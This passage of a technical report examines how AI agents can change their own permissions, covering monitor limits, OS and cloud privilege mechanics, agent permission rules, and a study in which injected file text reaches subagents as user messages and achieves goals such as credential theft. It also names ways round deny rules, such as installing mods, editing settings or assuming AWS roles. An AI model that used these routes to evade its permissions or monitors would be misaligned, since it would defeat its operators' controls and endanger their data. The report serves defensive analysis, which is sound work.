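Automated tools can also check whether an agent could gain a permission by dropping a component. Griesmayer and Morisset's tool, ATRAP, tests an access policy for resistance, meaning that withholding information never turns a refusal into a permission. It first searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, tries to prove resistance formally.

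ATRAP uses two shortcuts to make the search smaller. A policy that mentions only Austrian nationality treats all other nationalities alike, so ATRAP replaces them with a single stand-in value. With the 193 members of the United Nations as possible nationalities, there are 2¹⁹³ possible requests, but ATRAP needs to examine only four. It also compares each request only with those that have one item fewer. This is enough because, if withholding several items turns a refusal into a permit, removing them one at a time must include a step that does so.

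The same method works for active sets. Across the 12 allowed sets in the running example, there are 20 ways to drop one component. Only three of these add an operation, and in each the agent regains web.send by dropping C while R remains active.

The counterexample search is complete, so if it finishes without finding one, the policy is resistant. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of distinct conditions in the policy. In a test on 300 random policies, 252 were resistant. Griesmayer and Morisset warn that random policies may not represent the ones organisations use.

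Constructing a proof is usually faster than the complete search. ATRAP applies rules about a policy's structure and passes the result to Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. One rule is that a certain combination of two resistant policies is also resistant. On the simplest group of random policies, ATRAP proved all 957 resistant ones. On successively more complex groups, its success rate fell to 98%, 86%, 76%, 66% and 58% (503 of 861). The rules cover only some resistant policies, so a failed proof does not show that a policy is flawed. A developer then has to wait for the complete search or rewrite the policy in a form that the rules cover.

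However, resistance does not account for sequences. A configuration whose components contain only permissions is always resistant, but it can still allow customer records to leak.

### When every step is permitted but the result is not

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) study agents whose host checks each tool call separately. In their model, a run is locally authorized if every action meets its own condition when the agent takes it. A global policy covers the whole job, including the user's intent, what the user consented to, the purpose for which the agent may use information, where information came from, and delegated authority. They look for runs that are locally authorized but violate the global policy.

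Some violations are visible in a single run, such as breaking the rule against using web.send after db.read. A monitor that remembers the agent's earlier actions can enforce this rule.

Other violations become visible only when someone compares two runs. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free but may not reveal why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same hours are free, but the meeting is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are accurate and permitted. Together, they show that the confidential reason affected the offer. The purpose rule forbids this. For any two runs t and t′:

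if input(t) = input(t′) and view(t) = view(t′), then disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′)

Here, *view* is the part of the private information that the purpose allows the agent to use, and *disclosed* is the part of what the agent reveals that matters to the policy.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this rule, whatever model or method it uses. A single run always agrees with itself, so no run violates the rule on its own. Any alarm about a single run would therefore be false, so such a monitor can never raise one.

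The rule constrains the agent only if the permitted view leaves it some choice about what to disclose. If the view determined which slot to offer, no two runs could conflict and every agent would comply. The global policy as a whole requires comparison only if there are also two conflicting runs that are each locally authorized.

The result depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. If the assistant wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding slot 10 because of the interview, most people would want a monitor to raise an alarm. The definition counts that alarm as false because the rule applies only to pairs of runs. The theorem therefore rules out monitors that are never wrong in this sense, but a monitor could still be useful without being perfect.

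Comparing runs has limits too, because a language model's output is partly random. A difference between two runs may be due to chance, and even a large sample gives only statistical evidence. Alternatively, the host can generate the message using only the permitted view, so the private reason cannot affect it.

### Tests of the theory

Pandey and colleagues built AL-Synth to find violations automatically, using a constraint solver and no language model. It searches for the shortest run, or pair of runs, that passes every local check but violates the global policy. On models small enough to search exhaustively, its results matched those of an exhaustive search in all 72 combinations of eight kinds of violation and nine levels of monitoring. Finding one shortest violation took at most about 0.07 seconds for runs of up to 12 steps, while listing all 29,337 violations at seven steps took 118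 seconds. A reviewer who only needs to know whether a configuration is unsafe can therefore avoid much of the computation. However, a search to a fixed depth cannot rule out longer violations.

Nine language models also judged the scheduling example one action at a time. Eight never blocked it in 30 trials, and the ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in three. Given both runs together, eight models detected the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

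A live test examined a violation that is visible in a single run. Each calendar disclosure was permitted, but the disclosures together could exceed what the user had agreed to share. Without a guard, an agent using Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 violations. A guard that tracked the total disclosed left none and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent using Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. In a separate test of the scheduling problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak the hidden reason in any of 80 runs. The frequency of such failures therefore depends heavily on the model.

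The company's rule against using web.send after db.read stops customer records from influencing messages in hidden ways, as well as from being copied into them. If the company relaxed the rule to allow messages that contain no customer data, the agent could still let a customer's record determine which supplier it writes to, and checking each message on its own would not detect this.

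## How do operating systems and cloud services limit programs that change their own privileges?

Programs were changing their own permissions long before AI agents existed. Operating systems and cloud services differ in which permissions they let a program turn on by itself, which ones it can never regain after giving them up, and whether a denial still applies after the program switches permissions.

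### Unix user IDs

On a Unix system, the files and other resources a program can use depend mainly on its numeric user ID. User ID 0 belongs to root, who can access everything. A program normally runs with the ID of whoever started it, but some programs need more access. In *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity*, Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner describe a Mahjongg game that keeps high scores in a shared file. If every player could write to the file, players could cheat. The game therefore takes on the identity of the file's owner to record a score, then returns to the player's identity.

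Each process (a running program) has three user IDs. The real ID identifies who owns the process. The system uses the effective ID for most access decisions. The saved ID stores an earlier ID so that the process can return to it. Chen, Wagner and Dean, in *Setuid Demystified*, define two ways of dropping a privilege:

- **Temporarily:** the process removes the privileged ID from its effective ID but keeps it in its saved ID, and can restore it later.
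- **Permanently:** the process removes the privileged ID from all three, and can never restore it.

In RBAC terms, a temporary drop removes a role from the active set, while a permanent drop also removes it from the assigned roles.

Tsafrir and colleagues explain that holding a privilege only briefly limits the damage from programming mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file as root, while giving it up permanently protects against attackers. An attacker who takes over a process can make it issue any request it could already issue, including one to restore a privilege, and the system cannot tell who is behind it. A restriction that a program can lift therefore helps against the program's own mistakes but does not contain the program once it is compromised.

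A program can easily confuse a temporary drop in privileges with a permanent one, as the mail program sendmail did in version 8.12.0. It ran with the permissions of a group called smmsp, which could write to the mail queue. Before following risky instructions from a user, sendmail called setgid to give up the group permanently. But a process has real, effective and saved group IDs, and on some systems setgid changes all three only if the process has root's privileges. Sendmail no longer ran as root, so on those systems it kept smmsp as its saved group ID and could regain the group's permissions.

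| Moment | Real group | Effective group | Saved group |
|---|---|---|---|
| sendmail starts | user's group | smmsp | smmsp |
| sendmail calls setgid | user's group | user's group | smmsp |
| An attacker takes over and restores the group | user's group | smmsp | smmsp |

An older version, 8.10.1, did run as root and had a related problem, in which losing one privilege made it less able to give up the others. A Linux bug let the person starting sendmail remove the capability it needed to change all three of its user IDs. When sendmail then tried to give up root, the call reported success but changed only the effective ID.

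In 2008, Tsafrir and colleagues looked for a new example of a mistake in dropping privileges and found one in the first program they examined, the mail server Exim. To avoid such mistakes, Chen and colleagues recommend setting all three IDs explicitly, dropping group privileges before user privileges, and checking the result. One way to check is to try to restore the privilege and confirm that the attempt fails. The Linux manual page *setuid(2)* says that not checking whether the drop itself failed is a grave security error.

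Chen and colleagues also automated part of the review. They modeled every combination of user IDs a process could reach on Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD, and combined this with a model of a program's code. The combined model shows whether the program could still have root's ID at a point where it should be unprivileged. They also used their model of user IDs to find a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. After a certain sequence of calls, a process kept root's access to files even though none of its three user IDs was still root's.

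Unlike user IDs, Unix groups can act as denials. When a process opens a file, Unix applies the permissions for the owner, the file's group or everyone else, whichever fits first. If the group's permissions are narrower than everyone else's, members of the group cannot open a file that other users can. A member who could leave the group would gain access, just as dropping C restores web.send. Unix normally prevents this by letting only a process running as root change its list of additional groups, as Tsafrir and colleagues explain. CVE-2014-8989, a Linux flaw disclosed in 2014, let ordinary users get around that rule by dropping a group inside a user namespace, an isolated environment with its own user IDs. They could then open files that the group's members could not.

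### Linux capability sets

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into separate capabilities, such as reading any file or setting the system clock. This is meant to ensure that a compromised program with a few capabilities can do less damage than one running as root, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*. But one capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that the manual page says it could be called "the new root".

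A process has several sets of capabilities, and three of them matter most here:

- **Effective:** the capabilities that the kernel looks for when it checks a request.
- **Permitted:** the capabilities that the process can add to its effective set whenever it likes.
- **Bounding:** a limit on the capabilities that the process can gain by executing another program.

Removing a capability from the effective set alone is a temporary drop. If the process also removes it from the permitted set, it cannot simply put it back. It can regain the capability only by executing a program file that grants it, or one that runs as root. Leaving aside a further set for unprivileged programs, the kernel works out the new permitted set like this:

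new permitted = (inheritable ∩ file's inheritable) ∪ (file's permitted ∩ bounding)

The inheritable set contains capabilities that a process can keep when it runs a suitable program file. The bounding set does not limit capabilities kept this way, so a process has to clear a capability from both sets to avoid gaining it when it runs a program file.

Suppose a backup program has CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH, which lets it read any file, and an attacker takes over the program after one of these steps:

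| What the program has done | Can the attacker read any file? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes |
| Removed the capability from the effective set | Yes, after adding it back from the permitted set |
| Also removed it from the permitted set | Only by executing a program that grants it |
| Also removed it from the inheritable and bounding sets | No |

A process needs the CAP_SETPCAP capability to shrink its bounding set, which limits the capabilities it can gain, and it can never reverse the change. The process can still get a full set of capabilities by creating a user namespace, but they apply only to resources that belong to the namespace. Some capabilities that a process keeps can also undermine the limit. For example, an attacker could use CAP_SYS_MODULE to load code into the kernel, where capability sets would no longer restrict it.

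Linux also lets a process impose denials on itself that it cannot lift. A seccomp filter blocks chosen system calls (requests to the kernel), and it carries over to the process's children and any program it executes. If several filters apply, the kernel applies the most restrictive result. This is deny-overrides without the escape described earlier, because a process can add filters but not remove them. Before adding a filter, a process without CAP_SYS_ADMIN must set no_new_privs, which stops it from gaining privileges by executing programs and cannot be unset.

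### Assuming a role in AWS

In the cloud service Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can switch to another identity by assuming a role. Normally, the program's own policies must permit the switch, and the role's trust policy must accept that program. AWS then issues temporary credentials, which the program attaches to its requests.

The role's permissions replace the caller's instead of adding to them, which resembles the rule of one active role at a time. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, AWS does not evaluate the caller's policies when it decides on requests made with the new credentials, so any denials in those policies stop applying.

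Other limits still apply to the role:

- A **session policy** comes with the call that assumes the role, and can only narrow the role's permissions.
- A **permissions boundary** is a ceiling that an administrator attaches to the role. It grants nothing itself.
- A **service control policy** sets a ceiling for the users and roles in an organization's member accounts.

An action must fall within every limit that is present. If the role and the resource belong to the same account and no policy on the resource grants anything, the permissions are:

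permissions = (role ∩ session policy ∩ boundary ∩ organization) \ denials

An explicit denial in any policy that applies to the new session or to the resource always overrides an allow. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* applies this rule across policies on identities and policies on resources.

AWS illustrates these rules with a storage bucket called productionapp and a role that can list, read, write and delete the objects in it. Suppose a company's agent runs as an AWS user whose own policy lets it read and write those objects, explicitly denies deletion, and permits it to assume the role. The agent asks to delete one object:

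| Circumstances | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses its own credentials | Refused | The user's policy denies deletion |
| It assumes the role, with no further limits | Allowed | The role permits deletion, and the user's denial no longer counts |
| It assumes the role with a session policy for listing, reading and writing | Refused | Deletion is outside the session policy |
| The role has a permissions boundary that omits deletion | Refused | Deletion is outside the boundary |
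| The organization's policy denies deletion | Refused | The denial covers the role too |
| The bucket's policy denies deletion to everyone | Refused | The denial applies to every caller |

The denial in the user's policy protects the bucket only until the agent assumes the role. A denial in the bucket's policy is better here, because the agent reaches the same bucket whichever identity it uses.

The session policy is a weaker safeguard than it appears in the table because the caller supplies it, so an agent that assumes the role itself can leave the policy out. The policy limits the agent only if the host makes the call and passes the restricted credentials to the agent, and the agent has no other way to assume the role.

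An agent that switches to a role also keeps its original credentials, so it can use its own permissions for one request and the role's for the next. The role's credentials expire after an hour by default, but the agent can assume the role again as long as the company permits the switch.

The ceilings also have an exception. AWS distinguishes an explicit denial from an implicit one, in which no policy permits the action. If the bucket and the agent's role are in the same account and the bucket's policy grants deletion directly to the role session, an implicit denial in the session policy or the permissions boundary does not block deletion, but an explicit denial does. A company that wants to rule out deletion should therefore deny it explicitly rather than rely on a boundary that omits it.

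### Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a system for running software on a cluster of machines. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes permissions as "purely additive", which means that roles can grant permissions but not deny them. Programs have identities called service accounts, and an administrator gives a service account a role by creating a role binding. Every role bound to a program's service account is in force on every request, with no activation step.

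Kubernetes therefore has no denials for a program to escape and no roles for it to switch on, but the program may be able to create or edit roles and bindings. Kubernetes lets a user put a permission into a role only if the user already has that permission at the same scope. For example, a user who can read secrets in one namespace (a division of the cluster) cannot create a role that reads them everywhere. The same rule covers bindings, so users cannot assign a role that contains permissions they lack. Kubernetes enforces the rule in its programming interface, even if the cluster uses another authorization system.

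If every program in a group follows this rule, no sequence of edits can give the group a permission that none of its members had at the start, because each edit only passes on permissions that some member already has. This makes it easy to determine whether a right could leak, a question that is undecidable for access matrices in general.

Kubernetes makes two explicit exceptions to its rule that users can't grant permissions they don't have. A user with the "escalate" permission can add any permission to a role, and a user with the "bind" permission for a role can give that role to others without having its permissions. Administrators need to treat both as close to full control over whatever they cover.

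Programs can also gain access without editing a role. The standard edit role in Kubernetes does not let its holder see or change roles, but it does let the holder start a pod, the basic unit in which Kubernetes runs software, under any service account in the namespace. If one of those accounts can change deployments across the whole cluster, an agent with the edit role can run its own code as that account and change them too. The standard view role excludes secrets for a similar reason, since they can contain service accounts' credentials.

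A user can also gain privileges through impersonation. If a user with the right permission adds a certain header to a request, Kubernetes treats the request as coming from someone else. In an example from Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, a user named Clark tries to clear a machine of its work, and Kubernetes denies the request. Clark repeats the command as the user "superman" in an administrators' group, and it succeeds.

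In Kubernetes, the older impersonation permission lets its holder do everything the impersonated user can do. Version 1.36 added a narrower form, in beta and on by default, that requires one permission to impersonate a particular user and another for each kind of action. If these checks fail, Kubernetes falls back to the older permission, so adding the narrower permissions does not restrict an agent that still has the older one.

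Kubernetes administrators who need to block a request even when a role permits it can use admission policies, which check requests to create, change or delete objects after authorization. These policies do not check requests to read objects. The proposal *KEP-5681* would let Kubernetes' authorization systems return conditions that allow or deny a request.

### Eligible roles in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra is a service for managing users and their access. Its Privileged Identity Management feature (PIM) comes closest to the RBAC model of assigned and active roles. An administrator can give a user an active assignment, which needs no further step, or an eligible one, which the user must activate before using the role.

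PIM can attach conditions to activation that AddActiveRole lacks. Depending on the role's settings, the user may have to pass multifactor authentication, write a justification or wait for someone else's approval. Users cannot approve their own requests. The activation ends automatically after a period that the administrator sets, up to 24 hours, and the user can end it sooner. Eligibility for the role can also have an end date.

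Approval is optional. Without it, users decide for themselves when to activate a role, as in the 2001 RBAC proposal, although they leave a record and may have to authenticate again. Expiry prevents users from leaving a powerful role on by accident, but they can activate it again the next minute if they are still eligible. Entra's role assignments only add permissions, so activating one never removes a prohibition.

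Microsoft designed these steps for people. It does not permit eligible assignments for applications to roles that control Azure, its cloud service, because applications cannot complete the steps. An AI agent that signs in as an application can therefore have such a role only as an active assignment. But an agent that works inside an employee's signed-in session might be able to activate the employee's eligible roles if no step requires the employee or an approver.

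### What matters for AI agents

| System | What a program can switch on itself | What it cannot regain | Do denials survive a switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix user IDs | Its real or saved ID, or any ID if it runs as root | An ID it has removed from all three places | User IDs have none. Restrictive groups remain unless root changes them |
| Linux capabilities | Anything in its permitted set | A capability it has removed from every set | Seccomp filters do |
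| AWS roles | Any role that it may assume | Nothing, while it keeps its credentials and may still assume the role | Denials on the caller do not. Denials on the role, the resource or the organization do |
| Kubernetes | Nothing directly, though it may be able to impersonate users or start pods under other accounts | Nothing, as there is no switch to reverse | Roles have none. Admission policies still apply |
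| Entra PIM | Eligible roles, subject to the role's conditions | Nothing, while it stays eligible | Role assignments have none |

A denial still applies after a switch if it is attached to something the switch does not replace. A seccomp filter is attached to the process, a bucket policy to the data, and a service control policy to the organization. An AWS denial attached to the caller stops applying, as does C's denial of web.send, because the program replaces what the denial is attached to. A company could protect its customer data better by blocking sending at the network connection, which the agent uses whichever components are active.

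None of these systems erases data from a program's memory when the program loses the privilege it used to read that data. A Unix process that read a password file as root still has the contents in memory after it drops root, and any file it opened beforehand stays open. A careful programmer can close the files and overwrite the memory. A model's context is harder to clean, because text from the file may have influenced what the model wrote afterwards. In the running example, the host would have to remove web.send permanently before the agent activates C, so that customer records can't leave this way.

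Agents are also easier to hijack than the programs these mechanisms were built for. An attacker needed a programming error, such as a buffer overrun, to take over sendmail, but a sentence on a web page may be enough to misdirect an agent. Privileges that an agent can switch back on are therefore a greater risk. However, a hijacked agent may have less freedom than a hijacked process. An attacker who took over sendmail could make any system call, while injected text can only lead a model to request the tools that the host offers. If those tools do not include activation, the agent cannot restore a privilege. This protection is lost if the agent has a shell on a machine that also stores AWS credentials.

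Programmers put privilege drops at fixed points in the code, so Chen and colleagues could check them automatically. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a reviewer can't expect a drop at a particular line. The host could perform the drop itself, for example just before a web page enters the context. But a permanent drop won't work if the agent needs the privilege again later in the same job.

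Unix developers had the same problem with services that need privileges the whole time they run. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman proposed privilege separation, which splits a program into a small privileged process that carries out a limited set of requests and an unprivileged one that handles outside input. An agent could work similarly, with one context that reads web pages and another that has the privileges and accepts only narrowly defined requests from the first. As with one instance reviewing another's code, the separation is weaker if free text passes between the two.

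Time limits and written justifications also restrain an agent less than they restrain a person. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before a one-hour credential expires, and it can easily write a plausible reason for activating a role. Multifactor authentication and approval are stronger controls, as long as the agent cannot complete them itself.

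## How do current AI agents change their own permissions, and what has gone wrong?

In most current agents, ordinary software checks each tool call against written rules before running it. The model can usually start a skill or a subagent by itself, but a person normally has to approve a change of mode or a new rule. Agents differ in how they resolve conflicts between rules and in whether a denial still applies after the agent switches to another component.

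Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that developers run from a command line. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people host themselves and reach through messaging apps. Docker Agent runs agents that developers define in configuration files, and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent looks after software in Microsoft's cloud.

### Who switches components on and off

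Claude Code's model can automatically load a skill when it is relevant to the task. According to Anthropic, a setting in the skill's file controls whether the user or the model invokes it. Loading a skill adds text to the context and may also pre-approve tools for that turn.

The user chooses Claude Code's permission mode, which affects which calls need approval. Manual mode asks the user about most actions that could change something, plan mode allows only reading, and auto mode has a second model decide. The bypassPermissions mode skips the prompts. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a toolkit for building agents on the same software, which also lets the developer's program change the mode during a session.

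Plan mode works much like the offline mode X in the running example, because its purpose is to take operations away. The model can call the ExitPlanMode tool to request an exit, and the user normally approves the plan first. A developer can also write a hook, a script that runs before each tool call, to approve the exit without prompting the user. Claude Code therefore requires approval before a restriction is dropped, unlike DropActiveRole in the RBAC standard, but when a hook gives that approval, the check is only as strict as the hook.

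Docker's *Permissions* describes four safety modes for tool calls that no rule covers. Docker Agent labels each of these calls as safe, destructive or unknown. In strict mode, the user must confirm every call. Balanced and restricted modes both run safe calls automatically, but balanced mode requires confirmation for the rest and restricted mode denies them. Autonomous mode runs every call without confirmation. The user picks the mode, and can switch a session to autonomous by pressing one key at a confirmation prompt.

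Models often start subagents themselves, so the permissions those subagents inherit matter. Docker Agent keeps the session's safety mode across handoffs and delegated work. In Anthropic's toolkit, subagents inherit bypassPermissions, auto mode or acceptEdits (which approves file edits) from their parent, and the developer cannot set a different mode for one subagent. Anthropic warns that a subagent may have different instructions from the main agent and behave in a less constrained way. A developer worried about a particular subagent has to write deny rules or keep the parent in a more cautious mode.

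OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends withholding the tool that starts subagents from any agent that doesn't need it. If a job must stay in a sandbox (an isolated environment), the caller can require that the subagent be sandboxed, and OpenClaw will refuse to start it otherwise.

### Which rule wins

Claude Code, Docker Agent and Azure SRE Agent all sort their rules into calls to deny, calls to allow and calls to ask the user about. In all three, a matching denial normally wins. Anthropic adds that a narrow rule does not take precedence over a broad one, so a developer who denies every AWS command cannot then allow the single command that lists files. The products disagree about calls that match both an allow rule and an ask rule:

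| Rules that match the call | Claude Code | Docker Agent | Azure SRE Agent | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny and allow | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Follows the rule with the higher priority |
| Ask and allow | Asks | Runs the call | Runs the call | Follows the rule with the higher priority |

Suppose a developer allows all shell commands and adds an ask rule for publishing code. Claude Code asks before publishing, but Docker Agent publishes without asking because the allow rule overrides the ask rule. Docker tells developers to narrow the allow rule. In Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the same order of priority lets a user skip approval, within one conversation thread, for a tool they have already checked.

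Gemini CLI does not use deny-overrides. In Google's *Policy engine*, each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, and the matching rule with the highest final priority decides:

final priority = tier + priority / 1000

The tier is 1 for built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 4 for the user and 5 for an administrator. Tier 3, for rules in a project's folder, does not currently work. An administrator's denial with priority 20 has a final priority of 5.020, so it overrides any rule the user writes. A user's permission with priority 900 (4.900) overrides the same user's denial with priority 100 (4.100).

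This is the first-applicable rule from the XACML comparison, with numbers in place of list order. It makes exceptions easy to write, but a permissive rule with a high number can override an existing denial in the same tier. In Gemini CLI's yolo mode, a built-in rule allows every tool, but a user's denial still outranks it because built-in rules belong to the lowest tier.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode, including bypassPermissions. But mods, add-ons that can answer permission checks, can approve a call that a rule denies if the computer has no managed settings (rules that an administrator deploys) and the session does not use a Team or Enterprise login. Managed settings or such a login prevents this by default. An agent that found a way to install a mod might therefore get past a deny rule that it could not switch off.

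The name of the allowed_tools setting in Anthropic's toolkit is easy to misread, because the setting pre-approves the listed tools but does not limit the agent to them. If a developer lists only the tool for reading files and chooses bypassPermissions, the agent can still edit files and run shell commands.

### Denials that lapse with a component

In the running example, component C lets the agent read the customer database and denies web.send. A company that tried to build C would get a different result in each product.

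In Claude Code, C could be a skill that removes the sending tool for the turn that invokes it, using the setting that Xia and colleagues describe. The tool is available again on the next turn, even if customer records remain in the context, so the denial ends without the agent doing anything.

In Google's Gemini CLI, a permission rule can apply only in certain modes or only to one subagent. If a company denies web.send to the subagent that reads customer data, the rule does not apply to the main agent, which receives the subagent's answer and may be able to send it out.

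With OpenClaw, the company could give database access to a separate agent whose profile denies sending. But by default, agents on the same installation can message each other, and an agent outside a sandbox can read a sandboxed agent's sessions. Unless the company changes those defaults, customer records could still reach an agent that can send them.

Docker Agent stores denials in the user's settings or in the configuration file for a group of agents, so they still apply after a handoff within the group. The drawback is that web.send stays blocked even when no customer data is in use.

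In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, only global rules can deny, and custom agents and threads can only add permissions within those limits, so C can't be written. Switching to another custom agent never removes a denial, which prevents the escape described earlier. But the company has to either block web.send everywhere or find some other way to keep customer data inside.

Claude Code also has a command that replaces a whole set of rules by moving a session to another folder, where the new project's permission rules apply. A denial in the old project's settings presumably stops applying. Anthropic reserves the command for users, so the model cannot use it to get around a denial.

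### Who can edit the rules

Claude Code reads permission rules from files that belong to the user, the project and, in companies, an administrator. Downloading a project also downloads its settings, so Claude Code ignores the project's allow rules until the user confirms that they trust the folder. It applies the project's ask and deny rules immediately because those rules can only restrict what the agent does.

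An agent that edits files can often edit these settings too, so Claude Code treats its settings folder as a protected path. According to Anthropic, Claude Code never automatically approves writes to protected paths, except in bypassPermissions mode and in plan-mode sessions where that mode is available. An agent in bypassPermissions mode could therefore edit rules that later sessions will load. It could not override an administrator's managed settings this way, and an administrator can also disable the mode.

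A user's answer to a prompt can also become a rule. If a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, it saves the permission for later sessions in the same repository, but an approval for editing files lasts only until the session ends. Before version 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment.

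On Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI ignores the administrator's policies in the standard policy folder unless the root account owns the folder and other users cannot write to it. This stops an ordinary user from planting a permissive policy, but a mistake in the folder's ownership or permissions also disables every denial the administrator wrote there. Refusing to run until someone fixes the folder would be safer, for the same reason that an access system should not grant a request when its check is inconclusive.

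A Docker user may download an agent's configuration from a stranger, who can set its default safety mode to autonomous. The user's own choice always overrides that default. If the user has not chosen a mode, a new session would use the stranger's setting and run every call unless a denial or other mandatory check stops it.

OpenClaw gives its agents a tool that can read the configuration but not change it. An agent can request most lasting changes through a second tool, which converts the request into one of a fixed set of operations. The host makes a permitted change without a person's approval only if the agent's session has Full Access, and it rechecks the session's authority just before making the change. A session with Full Access therefore has administrative permissions, subject to any other restrictions the owner has set.

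An agent can also be changed through its skills. OpenClaw detects changes to skill files and updates the agent's list of skills on the next turn. An agent that can write to the skills folder can therefore give itself new skills during a session, and OpenClaw advises owners to treat the folder as trusted code.

### The products compared

The dates are those of the documentation.

| Product and date | Who switches components | What a switch changes | Can a component carry denials? | Which rule wins | When the change ends | Who can edit the rules |
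|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 25 November 2026 | The user sets the mode. The user or the model loads skills | A skill shows instructions and may pre-approve tools. A mode changes which calls need approval | Yes. Plan mode blocks edits, and a skill can remove tools | Deny, then ask, then allow | A skill's permissions end with the turn. A mode lasts until someone changes it | The user, the project and an administrator. The agent can in bypassPermissions mode, apart from managed rules |
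| Gemini CLI, 14 August 2026 | The user sets the mode. The model calls subagents | Which rules apply | Yes, through rules for one mode or subagent | Highest priority | When the mode or subagent changes, though saved approvals remain | The user, extensions and an administrator |
| OpenClaw, 8 September 2026 | The model can start subagents. The host updates the list of skills | A new skill becomes available. Another agent may have different permissions | Yes, in an agent's profile | For shell commands, the stricter policy | Scheduled jobs continue after the chat ends | The owner. An agent can request changes, without approval under Full Access |
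| Docker Agent, 23 November 2026 | The user sets the mode. Agents hand work to subagents | What happens to calls that no rule covers | Yes. Restricted mode denies unsafe calls, and configurations can list denials | Deny, then allow, then ask, then the mode | The mode survives handoffs and resumed sessions | The user and the configuration's author |
| Azure SRE Agent, undated | Custom agents and threads have their own rules | Adds permissions | No. Only global rules can deny | Deny, then allow, then ask | Thread rules cover one thread | Users can add permissions to a thread |

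According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a shell command normally runs on the real computer only if the policy, the list of permitted commands and any required approval all allow it, but a setting called full elevated access skips the approvals.

Several of these companies warn customers not to rely on the rules alone. Docker says its permissions help prevent accidents but are not a security boundary for untrusted agents. Anthropic gives a similar warning about rules for shell commands, because they match the text of a command and can miss the same program when it is invoked differently. These rules also cannot detect which files a script opens. Both companies recommend a sandbox for limits that must hold.

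### Requests for wider access in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to tools and data. For remote services, MCP builds on OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account. The program receives a token with a list of scopes, such as permission to read a calendar or to change it.

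The November 2025 version of the MCP specification lets a program ask for more scopes while it is running. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the service can refuse the request and name the missing scope. The agent's host can then send the user to the service's authorization page. If the user approves, the host receives a new token and repeats the request.

This is close to activating a role with approval. Because scopes contain no denials, only requests for additional scopes need guarding. The user can judge whether the requested scope sounds reasonable but may not know why the agent needs it. The authorization page would look the same if a web page had misled the agent into making the call that led to the request.

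Scopes limit what a service will do for the host, while the host's rules determine which of the service's tools the agent may use. A company can make Claude Code ask before every use of certain connected tools, even when the user's rules allow them or Claude Code is in bypassPermissions mode. Google warns that Gemini CLI can misread an MCP server's name if it contains an underscore, and security rules for that server may then fail without an error message.

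### Text that gains the standing of a user's request

An agent can also escalate its privileges without any change to its permission rules. AI companies train models to give more weight to instructions from developers and users than to text returned by a tool, such as the contents of a file. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) showed that agents can lose track of where text came from. When an agent delegates a task, the host presents the task to the subagent as a user's message, even if the main agent took it from a file.

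They distinguish two classes of escalation:

- **Tool-to-user escalation:** text from a tool later reaches a model as a user's message.
- **Tool-to-system escalation:** text from a tool later reaches a model among instructions that rank above the user's, such as the definition of a custom subagent.

In one test, Codex refused to start a server with an obvious back door when the instruction came from a file. A subagent that received the same instruction as a user message started the server. With automatic review switched on, a second model rated the action as high risk but approved it on the mistaken basis that the user had explicitly asked for it.

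He and colleagues tested six coding agents on 13 harmful goals, including stealing credentials, deleting a database and opening a computer to remote control. An outside attacker controlled files in the project that the agent was setting up, but not the user's request or the agent's settings. As a baseline, He and colleagues tried three known kinds of attack that left the text at its original level. These attacks achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and at most seven on any other agent. None of the attacks succeeded under automatic review, which Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code offer.

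Both kinds of escalation achieved all 13 goals on every agent, with and without automatic review where the agent offered it. The share of attempts that succeeded varied much more:

| Agent, version and model | Tool-to-user | Tool-to-user with review | Tool-to-system | Tool-to-system with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.210, Opus 4.8 | 31.7% | 37.1% | 86.7% | 76.5% |
| Codex 0.138.0, GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72.2% |
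| Gemini CLI 0.50.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61.7% | No review mode | 86.7% | No review mode |
| Qwen Code 0.21.4, Qwen3.7 Max | 61.7% | 59.1% | 65.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi 0.36.0, Kimi 3 | 64.9% | No review mode | 86.7% | No review mode |
| OpenCode 1.18.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.5% | No review mode | 86.7% | No review mode |

Most of the attacks that failed in the tool-to-user tests did so before the text reached the subagent as a user's message. Once the text got that far, 97.3% of attacks succeeded on average. Automatic review made little difference in these tests. On Claude Code, 13 of 41 attempts succeeded without it and 13 of 35 with it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

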